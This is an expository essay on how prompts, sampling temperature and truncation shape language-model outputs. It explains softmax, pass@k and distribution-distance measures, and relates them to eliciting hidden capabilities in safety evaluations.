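# Prompting, sampling temperature and the hidden capabilities of language models

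## How a prompt and a sampling setting shape what a model writes

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, and repeats. Users have two main ways to change what it writes without retraining it. They can change the prompt, which is the text they give the model to answer or continue, or the sampling settings, which control how the model picks among the likely next pieces. The most familiar setting is temperature, and raising it increases the chance that the model picks an unlikely piece.

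In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model five separate times to "Tell me a joke about coffee" and got the same joke each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Someone who wants a different joke can raise the temperature and ask again, or keep the temperature the same and rewrite the request, for instance by asking for five jokes at once, each with its probability.

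Can a prompt bring out answers, or a distribution of answers, that no temperature setting produces in practice? If so, what should an observer infer about a model from the answers it did not give? The qualifier "in practice" is needed because a model can have some chance of giving an answer and still not give it in a million tries.

This matters little when the missing answer is a joke, but it matters more when the answer is a working cyberattack and the person asking wants to know whether the model could help a criminal. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that testers who use only simple queries may seriously underestimate a model and what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has. The institute's list of methods includes writing prompts carefully,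 as well as generating many candidate answers and keeping the best. A tester with a fixed budget has to divide it between these two methods, and the sensible division depends on what each can elicit.

Failing to find dangerous behaviour in a model is weak evidence that the model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the worst behaviour an assessment uncovers is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to test models with elicitation methods, such as prompt engineering, that minimise underestimation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities, lists prompting quality and settings such as temperature among the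 things that can change a model's measured performance, so a test score describes a model together with its prompt and sampling settings.

### From text to probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or other fragments. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A customer-service model has read the tokens "refund", "order" and "please". Its toy vocabulary offers four possible next tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request.

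The model first turns everything it has read into a list of numbers, the vector $h$. In the example this is (1.0, 0.5); in a real model it is far longer. Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has a vector $w_i$ of its own and a constant $b_i$, both of which stay fixed once training ends. The score for token $i$ is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

For "look up the order", $w_i$ is (2.0, 1.0) and $b_i$ is zero, so the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Practitioners call these raw scores logits. They can be negative and they need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. A function called the softmax makes the conversion. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

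$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

| Next token | Logit | $e$ to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 |

Even the least suitable token keeps some probability, since $e$ raised to any finite power is greater than zero.

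The program then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and finds where it falls along the four probabilities laid end to end. A number below 0.637 selects the first token, one from there to 0.839 selects the second, and so on; 0.90 selects "ask for clarification". The program appends the selected token to the text and repeats the whole calculation on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal stress that chance enters this loop only at the random draw. With the same weights (the numbers that training fixed), the same text and the same numerical conditions, the logits are the same every time. If nothing else differs, five separate requests for a coffee joke therefore start from identical probabilities, and only the random draws can make the responses differ. The responses can end up very different, because each selected token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores.

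The probability of a complete answer follows from this loop. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the answer. Then

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{L} P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the probability of the first token given the prompt, multiplied by the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the last token. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt, under given sampling settings, make up the model's output distribution for that prompt.

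A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If every token of a twenty-token joke has probability 0.9, the joke has a probability of only about 0.12. For the joke to reach 0.9, its tokens must average about 0.995 each. A joke with probability one half would come up five times out of five only about 3% of the time, so the five identical coffee jokes suggest a probability well above a half, though a single published illustration is not enough to determine it exactly. The model must therefore have given the next token a probability close to 1 at nearly every step of that joke.

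With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model can produce about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ different sequences of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to list with their probabilities, so evaluators have to learn about a model's output distribution by sampling from it.

### Changing the draw

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common sampling settings using a strip of length one, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. Ordinary sampling is like throwing a dart at random at the strip and choosing the token it hits. Greedy decoding chooses the token with the longest piece, so under fixed conditions it gives the same answer every time.

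Temperature adjusts the model's probabilities before a token is sampled. A setting of 1 leaves them unchanged. A setting below 1 shifts probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones, and a setting above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. In the customer-service example, the probability of "look up the order" rises from 0.637 to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2. The adjustment happens at every token, so its effects build up over the length of an answer.

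Truncation removes the least probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Users commonly combine it with temperature, because a high temperature raises the probability of thousands of unlikely tokens that are mostly nonsense. The simpler version, top-k sampling, keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k$ set to 2, the customer-service model could only look up the order (now with probability 0.759) or escalate the case (0.241).

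Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens at every step, although the number of sensible next tokens can range from one or two to hundreds. The same $k$ can therefore let in nonsensical tokens after one text and exclude most of the reasonable ones after another. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, presents top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, as the remedy. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9 or 0.95, so the set grows when the probability is spread over more tokens.

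Top-k and top-p interact differently with temperature, as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones at every temperature. Top-p depends on the probabilities themselves, which do change. If the program applies temperature first and then top-p with $p$ at 0.95, the customer-service model keeps two tokens at a temperature of 0.5, three at 1 and all four at 2. A temperature of 2 can therefore have quite different effects in two experiments, depending on the truncation used and whether it came before or after temperature.

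Some current frontier models no longer let users set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove it unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which is not possible with GPT-6 Astra.

### Changing the text before the draw

In the product formula above, the prompt $x$ appears to the right of the bar in every factor, so the probability of every token in the answer depends on it. A prompt affects the output only through conditioning, which means placing text before an output so that all the later probabilities depend on it.

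A prompt affects what the model writes through the vector $h$, which the model computes from all the preceding text. Rewriting a request changes $h$ but not the token vectors $w_i$. A different $h$ gives every token in the vocabulary a different score, and a token that ranked four-thousandth after one prompt may rank first after another. The change can also vary from one part of the answer to another. A prompt that asks for a joke in the form of an error message makes some openings much more likely, and those openings alter what follows them.

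A prompt is all the text given to the model. Besides what the user types, it can include standing instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier turns of the conversation, documents fetched by a search and the output of other programs. Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a few common styles of prompting. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, and a few-shot prompt adds worked examples for the model to follow. Chain-of-thought prompting encourages the model to write out intermediate steps before the answer. The answer then depends on those steps, so the model has in effect written part of its own prompt.

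Karbasi also remarks, correctly, that temperature does not change what a model knows, but this does not distinguish it from prompting, which also leaves the weights unchanged. The two methods differ in when they act. Temperature reshapes probabilities that the model has already computed, while a new prompt makes the model compute different ones. This does not necessarily mean that prompting reveals more of what a model can do, because a prompt can be badly chosen, and an answer that is rare after one wording may be just as rare after the next hundred. A prompt that contains enough information may also supply the answer that the tester hoped to find in the model.

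### What training does to the spread of answers

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may answer a request for a joke with a joke or with a list of further requests, since either could plausibly come next on a web page. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras describe its usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations of good answers. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that score well, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program has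 confirmed are correct. Each step changes the model's weights, which changes the logits it computes after any prompt.

Post-training makes models far more useful, but it also tends to narrow their answers. In the extreme form, which researchers call mode collapse, the model concentrates its probability on one or a few answers when many would do. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) traces the narrowing to post-training rather than to the base model. However, one of the three training lines that Karouzos and colleagues followed, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, kept most of its variety. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to human raters, who prefer text that feels familiar, whereas Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the mix of training data.

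The model probably keeps telling the police-report joke because of post-training, and the base model would probably have produced other coffee jokes. A different prompt may still produce those jokes, or post-training may have made them so improbable that neither a new prompt nor a higher temperature will bring them back with reasonable effort.

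## What it means to reach an output

Whether reasonable effort will recover a missing joke depends on how much effort counts as reasonable and whether a paraphrase counts as the same joke. Researchers who disagree about prompting and sampling often mean different things by saying that a model "can" produce an answer, so defining the word resolves part of their disagreement.

### Possible outputs

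The weakest definition counts an output as reachable if its probability is above zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls the softmax "dense", meaning that it gives every token a nonzero probability. Without truncation, every text that fits within the model's length limit is therefore possible after every prompt. Truncation, such as the probability thresholds that *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) examines, makes any text that needs a removed token impossible.

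Even random typing meets this definition. A program that picks 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about one chance in $10^{940}$ of typing a particular 200-token proof. Because that chance is above zero, the program can prove the theorem in this sense, and so can every language model, however badly trained. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, accept that nearly every answer is possible in principle but describe many correct ones as "effectively invisible under finite sampling". Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, see a similar weakness in measures of variety based only on which texts have a probability above zero. Changing the temperature does not change that set of texts, so these measures cannot detect its effect.

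In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) tighten the definition in two steps. They first keep only sentences whose probability exceeds some threshold, then ask whether a user can find a starting text that makes a given sentence or meaning almost certain. The two stricter senses used below, affordable and typical, are defined in much the same way.

### Affordable and typical outputs

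An output is affordable if it turns up within a stated number of samples. If each sample produces it with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ samples miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Probability per sample | Chance within 100 samples | Chance within 1,000 samples | Samples for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.997% | almost 100% | 7 |
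| 0.01 | 63% | 99.996% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 693,000 |

If an output has a small probability $p$ of appearing in each sample, it takes about $0.69/p$ samples to have an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about $3/p$ to have a 95% chance. Whether that many samples is practical depends on how much computing each one takes. A thousand jokes take little, while a thousand attempts at a software project could take thousands of hours.

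When the outputs are answers that somebody can mark right or wrong, researchers average this chance over a set of problems and call the result pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They could not observe $p$ directly, so they sampled $n = 200$ programs for each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed the problem's tests, and calculated

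$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible batches of $k$ programs, drawn from the 200, that contain no correct one. If one program in the 200 is correct, a batch of 100 includes it half the time, so the estimate of pass@100 for that problem is 0.5. Putting 1/200 into the simpler formula gives only 0.39. Chen and colleagues prove that the simpler formula is biased, and its estimates are too low on average. The three sample problems they print had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts would almost certainly solve the first, and would solve the second about 84% of the time and the third about 5%.

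An output is typical if the model usually gives it, say more than half the time. Some requests have no typical output. A model asked to invent a surname, for example, might give any of thousands of answers, none with a probability above 1%.

For problems with right answers, the closest common measure of reaching an output is pass@1, the average success rate of a single sample. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "what a user would experience from a single query". Models with the same pass@1 can still differ in how many problems they solve over repeated attempts, as Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Pass@k* with two imaginary models. Model A solves each problem in half of its attempts, while Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but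 with ten attempts per problem A solves 99.9% of them and B still solves 50%. Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its samples. With τ at 0.8, A scores zero and B scores 50%.

The gap between what a model typically outputs and what it can output in a few samples can be large. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) looked at 186 geometry problems that a model got wrong under greedy decoding. For 79% of them, a pool of 16 samples contained the right answer.

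A model can also reach a correct answer by luck within a feasible number of attempts. Dragoi and colleagues tested a model on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values, and with 8,192 attempts per question it found the right answer to every question at least once. Random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 100 guesses about 97% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* recommends keeping the number of attempts, $k$, between 2 and 32 for this reason. That seems too strict as a general rule, since random guessing won't produce a long working program in a thousand tries, but when there are few possible answers, the success rate needs comparing with that of random guessing.

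### Reaching a whole distribution

Some users want a spread of answers. Suppose a user asks a model to simulate a fair coin, and the model answers "heads" 90% of the time. Both answers can be reached with few samples, since ten samples include at least one "tails" 65% of the time. But the distribution is still wrong, and drawing more samples will not correct it.

Total variation distance measures the error by adding up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and halving the total. For the coin, this is half of 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.4. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move from one answer to another to make the distributions match, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Verine and colleagues calculate it from the overlap, adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each answer and subtracting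 the sum from 1. For the coin, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the distance is again 0.4.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, puts much more weight on answers that the model almost never gives. For a target distribution $P$ and a model's distribution $Q$, it is

$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the target, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the target and its probability under the model. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

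| The model's chance of "heads" | Total variation distance from a fair coin | KL divergence of the fair coin from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 1.61 |
| 100% | 0.50 | infinite |

Greedy decoding, or truncation that removes "tails", would produce the bottom row. Total variation hardly changes between the last two rows because only 1% of the probability has moved, but KL divergence becomes infinite because "tails" has gone from rare to impossible.

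KL divergence also determines roughly how many draws from $Q$ are needed to estimate averages under $P$ by reweighting. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the number is about $e^{D(P\|Q)}$. For a single coin flip, that is very few. If each answer is a string of 100 flips, the divergence is a hundred times larger, about 51, and the number of draws is around $10^{22}$, give or take several powers of ten. A modest bias at each token can therefore make the number of draws needed for a distribution over long texts impractically large.

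### Texts and meanings

A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of $0.9^{200}$, about 7 in 10 billion. An evaluator would need almost a billion samples for an even chance of seeing that exact text. Yet the model may give the same advice every time in slightly different words, so an answer whose exact wording is out of reach may still be typical in content.

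To get the probability of a meaning, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) adds up the probabilities of all the texts that express it:

$$P(\text{meaning}\mid x)=\sum_{y\ \text{with that meaning}}P(y\mid x)$$

The most likely text does not always have the most likely meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability. If a model gave "computer" 0.3, "PC" 0.25 and "television" 0.4, greedy decoding would pick "television", even though the two words for a computer have a combined probability of 0.55. The probability of a meaning also appears to be informative. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that in base models the frequency of the most common meaning is a good guide to the chance that it is correct, even though those models learned only to predict tokens.

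An evaluator still has to decide which texts mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in one group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count once. This rule wrongly separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" on a question about the launch of a television service. Automatic tools make worse mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested one common kind on pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, and it gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. An evaluator using that tool would see variety that is not there. Another kind gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact, so an evaluator using it would miss real differences.

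For some purposes a measurable property can stand in for meaning. Chen and colleagues treat all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, however they are written. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask which values of a property, such as a text's length or formality, a user can reach by prompting. They divide the range into $N$ bins, ignore any bin with a probability below $p$, and calculate how many samples are needed to land in every other bin at least once, with a chosen confidence. With ten bins, a cut-off of 5% and 95% confidence, their formula gives 104 samples. The guarantee covers only prompts drawn at random the same way as the test prompts, so a carefully chosen prompt might still reach a bin that no sample reached.

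### Recognising the right answer

A correct answer among a million samples is useless to someone who cannot identify it. Suppose one of a million sampled proofs is correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof but also accepts one wrong proof in a thousand. It will accept about 1,000 wrong proofs along with the correct one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raises this problem for software tests and for language models acting as judges, both of which sometimes accept incorrect work.

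Chen and colleagues note that pass@k assumes an oracle, a perfect judge that already has the tests. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one correct program within 100 samples for 77.5% of their problems. When they instead selected the program with the highest average log-probability per token, without running any tests, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that without an automatic checker, common ways of choosing among samples stop improving at around 100 samples, although the share of problems with at least one correct sample keeps rising.

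Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that sampling alone cannot close this gap. In their construction, one unknown option out of many is bad, and the model proposes all of them equally often. Nearly every proposal is good, but the proposals follow the same pattern whichever option is bad, so no number of them reveals which one to avoid. Only outside information, such as a test or a proof checker, can do that, though the checker need not be perfect. On a benchmark of real software repairs, a small model fixed 67.0% of the faults in one attempt and produced at least one correct fix in eight attempts for 79.0%. A selection procedure without access to the benchmark's hidden tests reached 76.4%.

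Whether a checker is needed depends on the purpose. A student who wants one correct proof needs a checker to find it among the wrong ones. But a chatbot's dangerous advice can do harm without anyone selecting it, so the difficulty of selection doesn't give the company running the chatbot the same protection. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, advice with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one conversation will appear about once a day.

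### The senses behind the dispute

Disputes about hidden capabilities often mix these senses. The argument that a prompt adds nothing because the model already gave the answer some probability relies on possible reach, and by that standard the random typist can reach the answer too. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) relies on affordable reach when it treats pass@k as a measure of a model's reasoning potential and takes failure over a vast number of samples as a sign that a problem is beyond the model. Dragoi and colleagues ask for reliability, which is closer to typical reach. Much of the case for prompting is also about reliability. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) took the 75 likeliest next tokens after a passage and searched for short prompts that would make each one the model's top choice. Prompts of fewer than ten tokens succeeded at least 89% of the time.

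Suppose a new prompt raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to 0.6. Its supporters can rightly say that it brought the answer within typical reach, meaning that the model now usually gives it. Critics can reply that the answer was already within practical reach, meaning that a feasible number of samples would probably include it, since 3,000 samples of the old prompt would have included it 95% of the time. They are also right, provided that someone could have recognised the answer. Possible reach requires only a nonzero probability, which the answer had under both prompts, so "reach" below means practical or typical reach. A claim of practical reach is incomplete without the number of samples, the sampling settings and the rule for deciding what counts as the answer.

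If a prompt contains a proof and asks the model to copy it, that proof becomes a typical output. The model has reached the proof, but the copy is no evidence that it could have found the proof itself, so whether a model reached an answer is a separate question from who supplied it. Even when a prompt reveals nothing about the answer, finding that prompt uses samples. An evaluator who tries 500 prompts with 20 samples each has used 10,000 samples, and a fair comparison allows the same number to someone who keeps the original prompt and changes only the temperature.

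## What temperature can and cannot change

An evaluator who keeps the original prompt and changes only the temperature works with probabilities that the model has already computed. Suppose the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$. At temperature $T$, the sampling program raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and divides by the total:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

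Dividing every logit by $T$ before applying the softmax is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At a temperature of 2, each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. In the customer-service example, this raises the probability of "deny the request" from 0.019 to 0.079 and reduces the number of samples needed for an even chance of seeing it from 36 to 9.

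As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. If several tokens tie for most likely, they share the probability equally. As $T$ grows without limit, the exponent $1/T$ approaches zero, so every probability raised to that power approaches 1 and all tokens in the vocabulary become equally likely.

Between these limits, the order of the tokens never changes. After the adjustment, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

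$$\frac{q_i}{q_j}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

If token $i$ was the more likely of the two, the ratio in brackets is above 1 and stays above 1 when raised to any positive power. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove a kind of converse. Temperature is the only linear adjustment, meaning one that replaces the logits with weighted sums of one another plus constants, that never changes which token comes first.

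Because temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, it can raise each token's probability only so far. The token in fourth place has three others at least as likely, so its probability cannot exceed a quarter at any temperature, and a token in four-thousandth place cannot exceed 1 in 4,000. The second-placed token cannot exceed a half, so a text that contains any token other than the model's first choice has a probability of at most a half. The greedy text is therefore the only exact text that temperature can make typical. If the police-report joke is the greedy answer, as five identical draws suggest, no temperature will make the model usually tell any other specific joke word for word. A meaning can exceed this limit because several texts can express it, as when "computer" and "PC" together outweighed "television".

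### The order of whole texts

The proof holds for next tokens after a fixed text, but not for complete answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). Ten equally likely continuations can follow A, and only one can follow B.

| Temperature | Each of the ten texts starting with A | The text starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.400 |
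| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.308 |
| 0.176 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.017 |

At a temperature of 1, the B text is by far the most likely, but below about 0.18 each A text is more likely than it. Lowering the temperature favours A at the first step, while the ten continuations stay equally likely at the second. The program rescales each step separately, without accounting for how many ways the text could continue.

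A program could instead raise the probability of each complete text to the power $1/T$ and rescale once. That would keep the texts in the same order of probability, and at a temperature of 0.5 it would give the B text a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.31. But it would require summing over every possible text, so ordinary software adjusts one token at a time. Some newer sampling methods approximate the whole-text version.

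Raising the temperature can even make answers less varied. Entropy, the usual measure of spread, is the average of $-\ln p$ over a distribution's outcomes. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the effective number of outcomes, which is how many equally likely outcomes would have the same entropy. In the table, the effective number of texts is 11 at a temperature of 0.176, 7.8 at 1 and 7.1 at 2. Higher temperatures send more answers to B, where there is nothing left to vary. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature never reduces the entropy of a single token choice, but they also give a two-token model in which it reduces the entropy of the text. They leave open how often this happens in real language models.

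### Why high temperatures add errors

Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens that would continue a text well and 99,990 that would not. The good tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally, and the bad ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. Each good token is then about ten million times as likely as each bad one. A temperature of 2 reduces this ratio to its square root, about 3,160. But there are 9,999 bad tokens for every good one, so the bad tokens together become about three times as likely as the good ones.

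| Temperature | Chance that the next token is bad | Chance of 20 good tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 1.2 | 1.4% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 76% | about 4 in 10 trillion |

The last column assumes the same split at every step. Real text may be worse, because one bad token can lead to others.

Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, measured this leak in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as it answered 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At each step they found the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the probability before the temperature adjustment. After the adjustment, 2% of the probability lay outside that set at a temperature of 0.8, and 13% at 1.5. The 13% figure is probably much too low, because they calculated it from only the 200 highest-scoring tokens, and at 88% of the positions the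 sampled token was not among those 200.

Two language models then ranked the three answers to each prompt for creativity and were told to penalise incoherence. One put the answer from the highest temperature last for all 500 prompts, and the other did so for 499. Three of the paper's authors, who could not see the temperatures, agreed on nearly all of the 150 prompts they ranked. The judges were much more divided between the answers at 0.3 and 0.8. Temperature therefore has a safe range, within which its effect on quality was modest.

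### What truncation repairs

Truncation solves the problem of the ten good tokens, because top-k sampling with $k$ set to 10 removes every bad token at any temperature. If the good tokens had unequal probabilities, a high temperature could then even them out without letting any bad tokens through.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. At each step, they gave the truncation rule the number of valid next tokens, but not which ones they were. With a suitable temperature, the model named only real states and named them equally often. It had ranked every valid token above every invalid one, so temperature and truncation were enough to produce the right distribution. Ordinary truncation rules, which have to estimate where to cut, did worse.

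Truncation keeps only the top of the ranking, so it cannot separate good tokens from bad ones when they are mixed throughout it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found such mixing when a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, wrote stories. They appended each candidate token to the text, let the model complete the story greedily and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. As they moved the cut-off down the ranking, bad tokens soon appeared, but good ones continued to appear much further down.

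These losses multiply over a text. If a cut-off strict enough to keep out bad tokens also removes a fifth of the good continuations at each of 20 positions, only about 1% of the good texts remain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for every rule that keeps the top of the ranking, including rules that choose a new cut-off at each step. They also prove a limit for temperature without truncation when every good token outranks every bad one and probabilities shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next. In that case, any temperature low enough to make nearly all the output good loses at least about half of the possible variety at each position where there was a choice. Over ten such positions, the effective number of texts is at most about a thousandth of the number of good ones.

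To measure the effect of this mixing, the researchers built a filter that let through only tokens already judged good, and applied it to just the first two tokens of each answer. The answers averaged 0.40 on a measure of variety in meaning, compared with 0.33 for top-k and 0.25 for top-p at their best settings, though individual scores varied widely. The filter worked because someone had already checked which tokens were good, and neither the temperature nor the ranking contains that information.

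### Gains and losses over a whole answer

A higher temperature can still help a lot when a good answer depends on one unlikely choice. Suppose a 20-token answer has nineteen tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and one with a probability of 0.001, with a single alternative at every step. At a temperature of 1, the program needs about 840 samples for an even chance of producing this answer. At 1.8 it needs about 136, because the rare token has become twenty times as likely. At 3 it needs about 314, because it too often misses one of the nineteen easy tokens. With thousands of bad alternatives at each step, the best temperature would be lower and the gain smaller.

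Verine and colleagues, whose measure of overlap between distributions appeared above, study the same rise and fall for whole distributions. They separate two kinds of success. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under some target distribution, such as human writing, and recall is the share of the target that the model covers. Since every text is possible at every temperature, Verine and colleagues count an answer as covered only to the extent that the model gives it a reasonable probability. For a target $P$ and a model $Q$,

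$$\text{recall}_\lambda=\sum_y \min\left(P(y),\,\frac{Q(y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, an answer counts in full if the model gives it at least a tenth of its target probability. A model that answers "heads" 90% of the time has full recall of a fair coin, while one that answers "heads" 99% of the time has a recall of 0.6. Precision is the same sum calculated with a high $\lambda$, then multiplied by $\lambda$.

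Their first theorem limits precision at high temperatures. Let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary, $L$ the length of the text, $|S|$ the number of acceptable texts and $Z$ the largest gap between any two logits at a single step. Then

$$\text{precision}\le\frac{|S|}{V^L}\,e^{ZL/T}$$

After the temperature adjustment, every token is at least $e^{-Z/T}$ times as likely as the most likely one. The top token's probability is therefore at most $e^{Z/T}/V$, and the probability of a text of $L$ tokens is at most $(e^{Z/T}/V)^L$. Summing this over the acceptable texts gives the bound on precision, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the bound on recall. As the temperature rises, $e^{Z/T}$ approaches 1, so the bound on precision approaches the share of all possible texts that are acceptable, which is tiny.

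At ordinary temperatures the theorem's bound may not restrict anything. For a single token in the example with ten good tokens, $Z$ is about 16.1. At a temperature of 2, the bound on the share of good tokens is 0.32, and the true share is 0.24. At 1.5 the bound is 4.6, which is no restriction because a share can't exceed 1, although nearly a fifth of the tokens are already bad.

Verine and colleagues therefore work through a simplified case in which the model matches the target except at two positions. At one it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at the other it gives a little probability to unacceptable tokens. Raising the temperature reduces the first error but worsens the second, so recall commonly rises to a peak and then falls below its value at a temperature of 1. This fall is certain if the vocabulary is much larger than the set of acceptable tokens, or if the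 model was already close to the target.

In their experiments, small models that wrote out multiplication problems behaved as this predicts, and recall eventually dropped to zero. With story writing and the programming problems in the CodeContests benchmark, recall improved little or not at all before it fell. Lowering the temperature nearly always raised precision and reduced recall. The researchers also retrained models with objectives that reward coverage. On stories, one such objective raised the recall of the small model Olmo-1B from 8.9% to 12.6% and left its precision at about 81%.

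Their results on code need more care, because they define recall there as pass@100 minus pass@1, which can grow just because single attempts get worse. On a set of short Python problems, Olmo-1B with ordinary training had a pass@1 of 42.0% and a recall of 36.6% at a temperature of 1, which add up to a pass@100 of 78.6%. At a temperature of 1.6, recall rose to 47%, but pass@1 fell to 20% and pass@100 to 67%. The objectives designed for coverage also gave this model a lower pass@100 than ordinary training did, between about 55% and 76%. For a second model, based on Llama, they raised pass@100 from about 48% to as much as 52%.

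### Matching the spread without matching the distribution

Temperature is a single number, so it can usually set one summary statistic of the output to a chosen value. As Mattei and Loureiro describe, adjusting the temperature at one step picks the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model's original distribution among all those with a given entropy. Staying this close to the model helps only if the model's relative probabilities were right.

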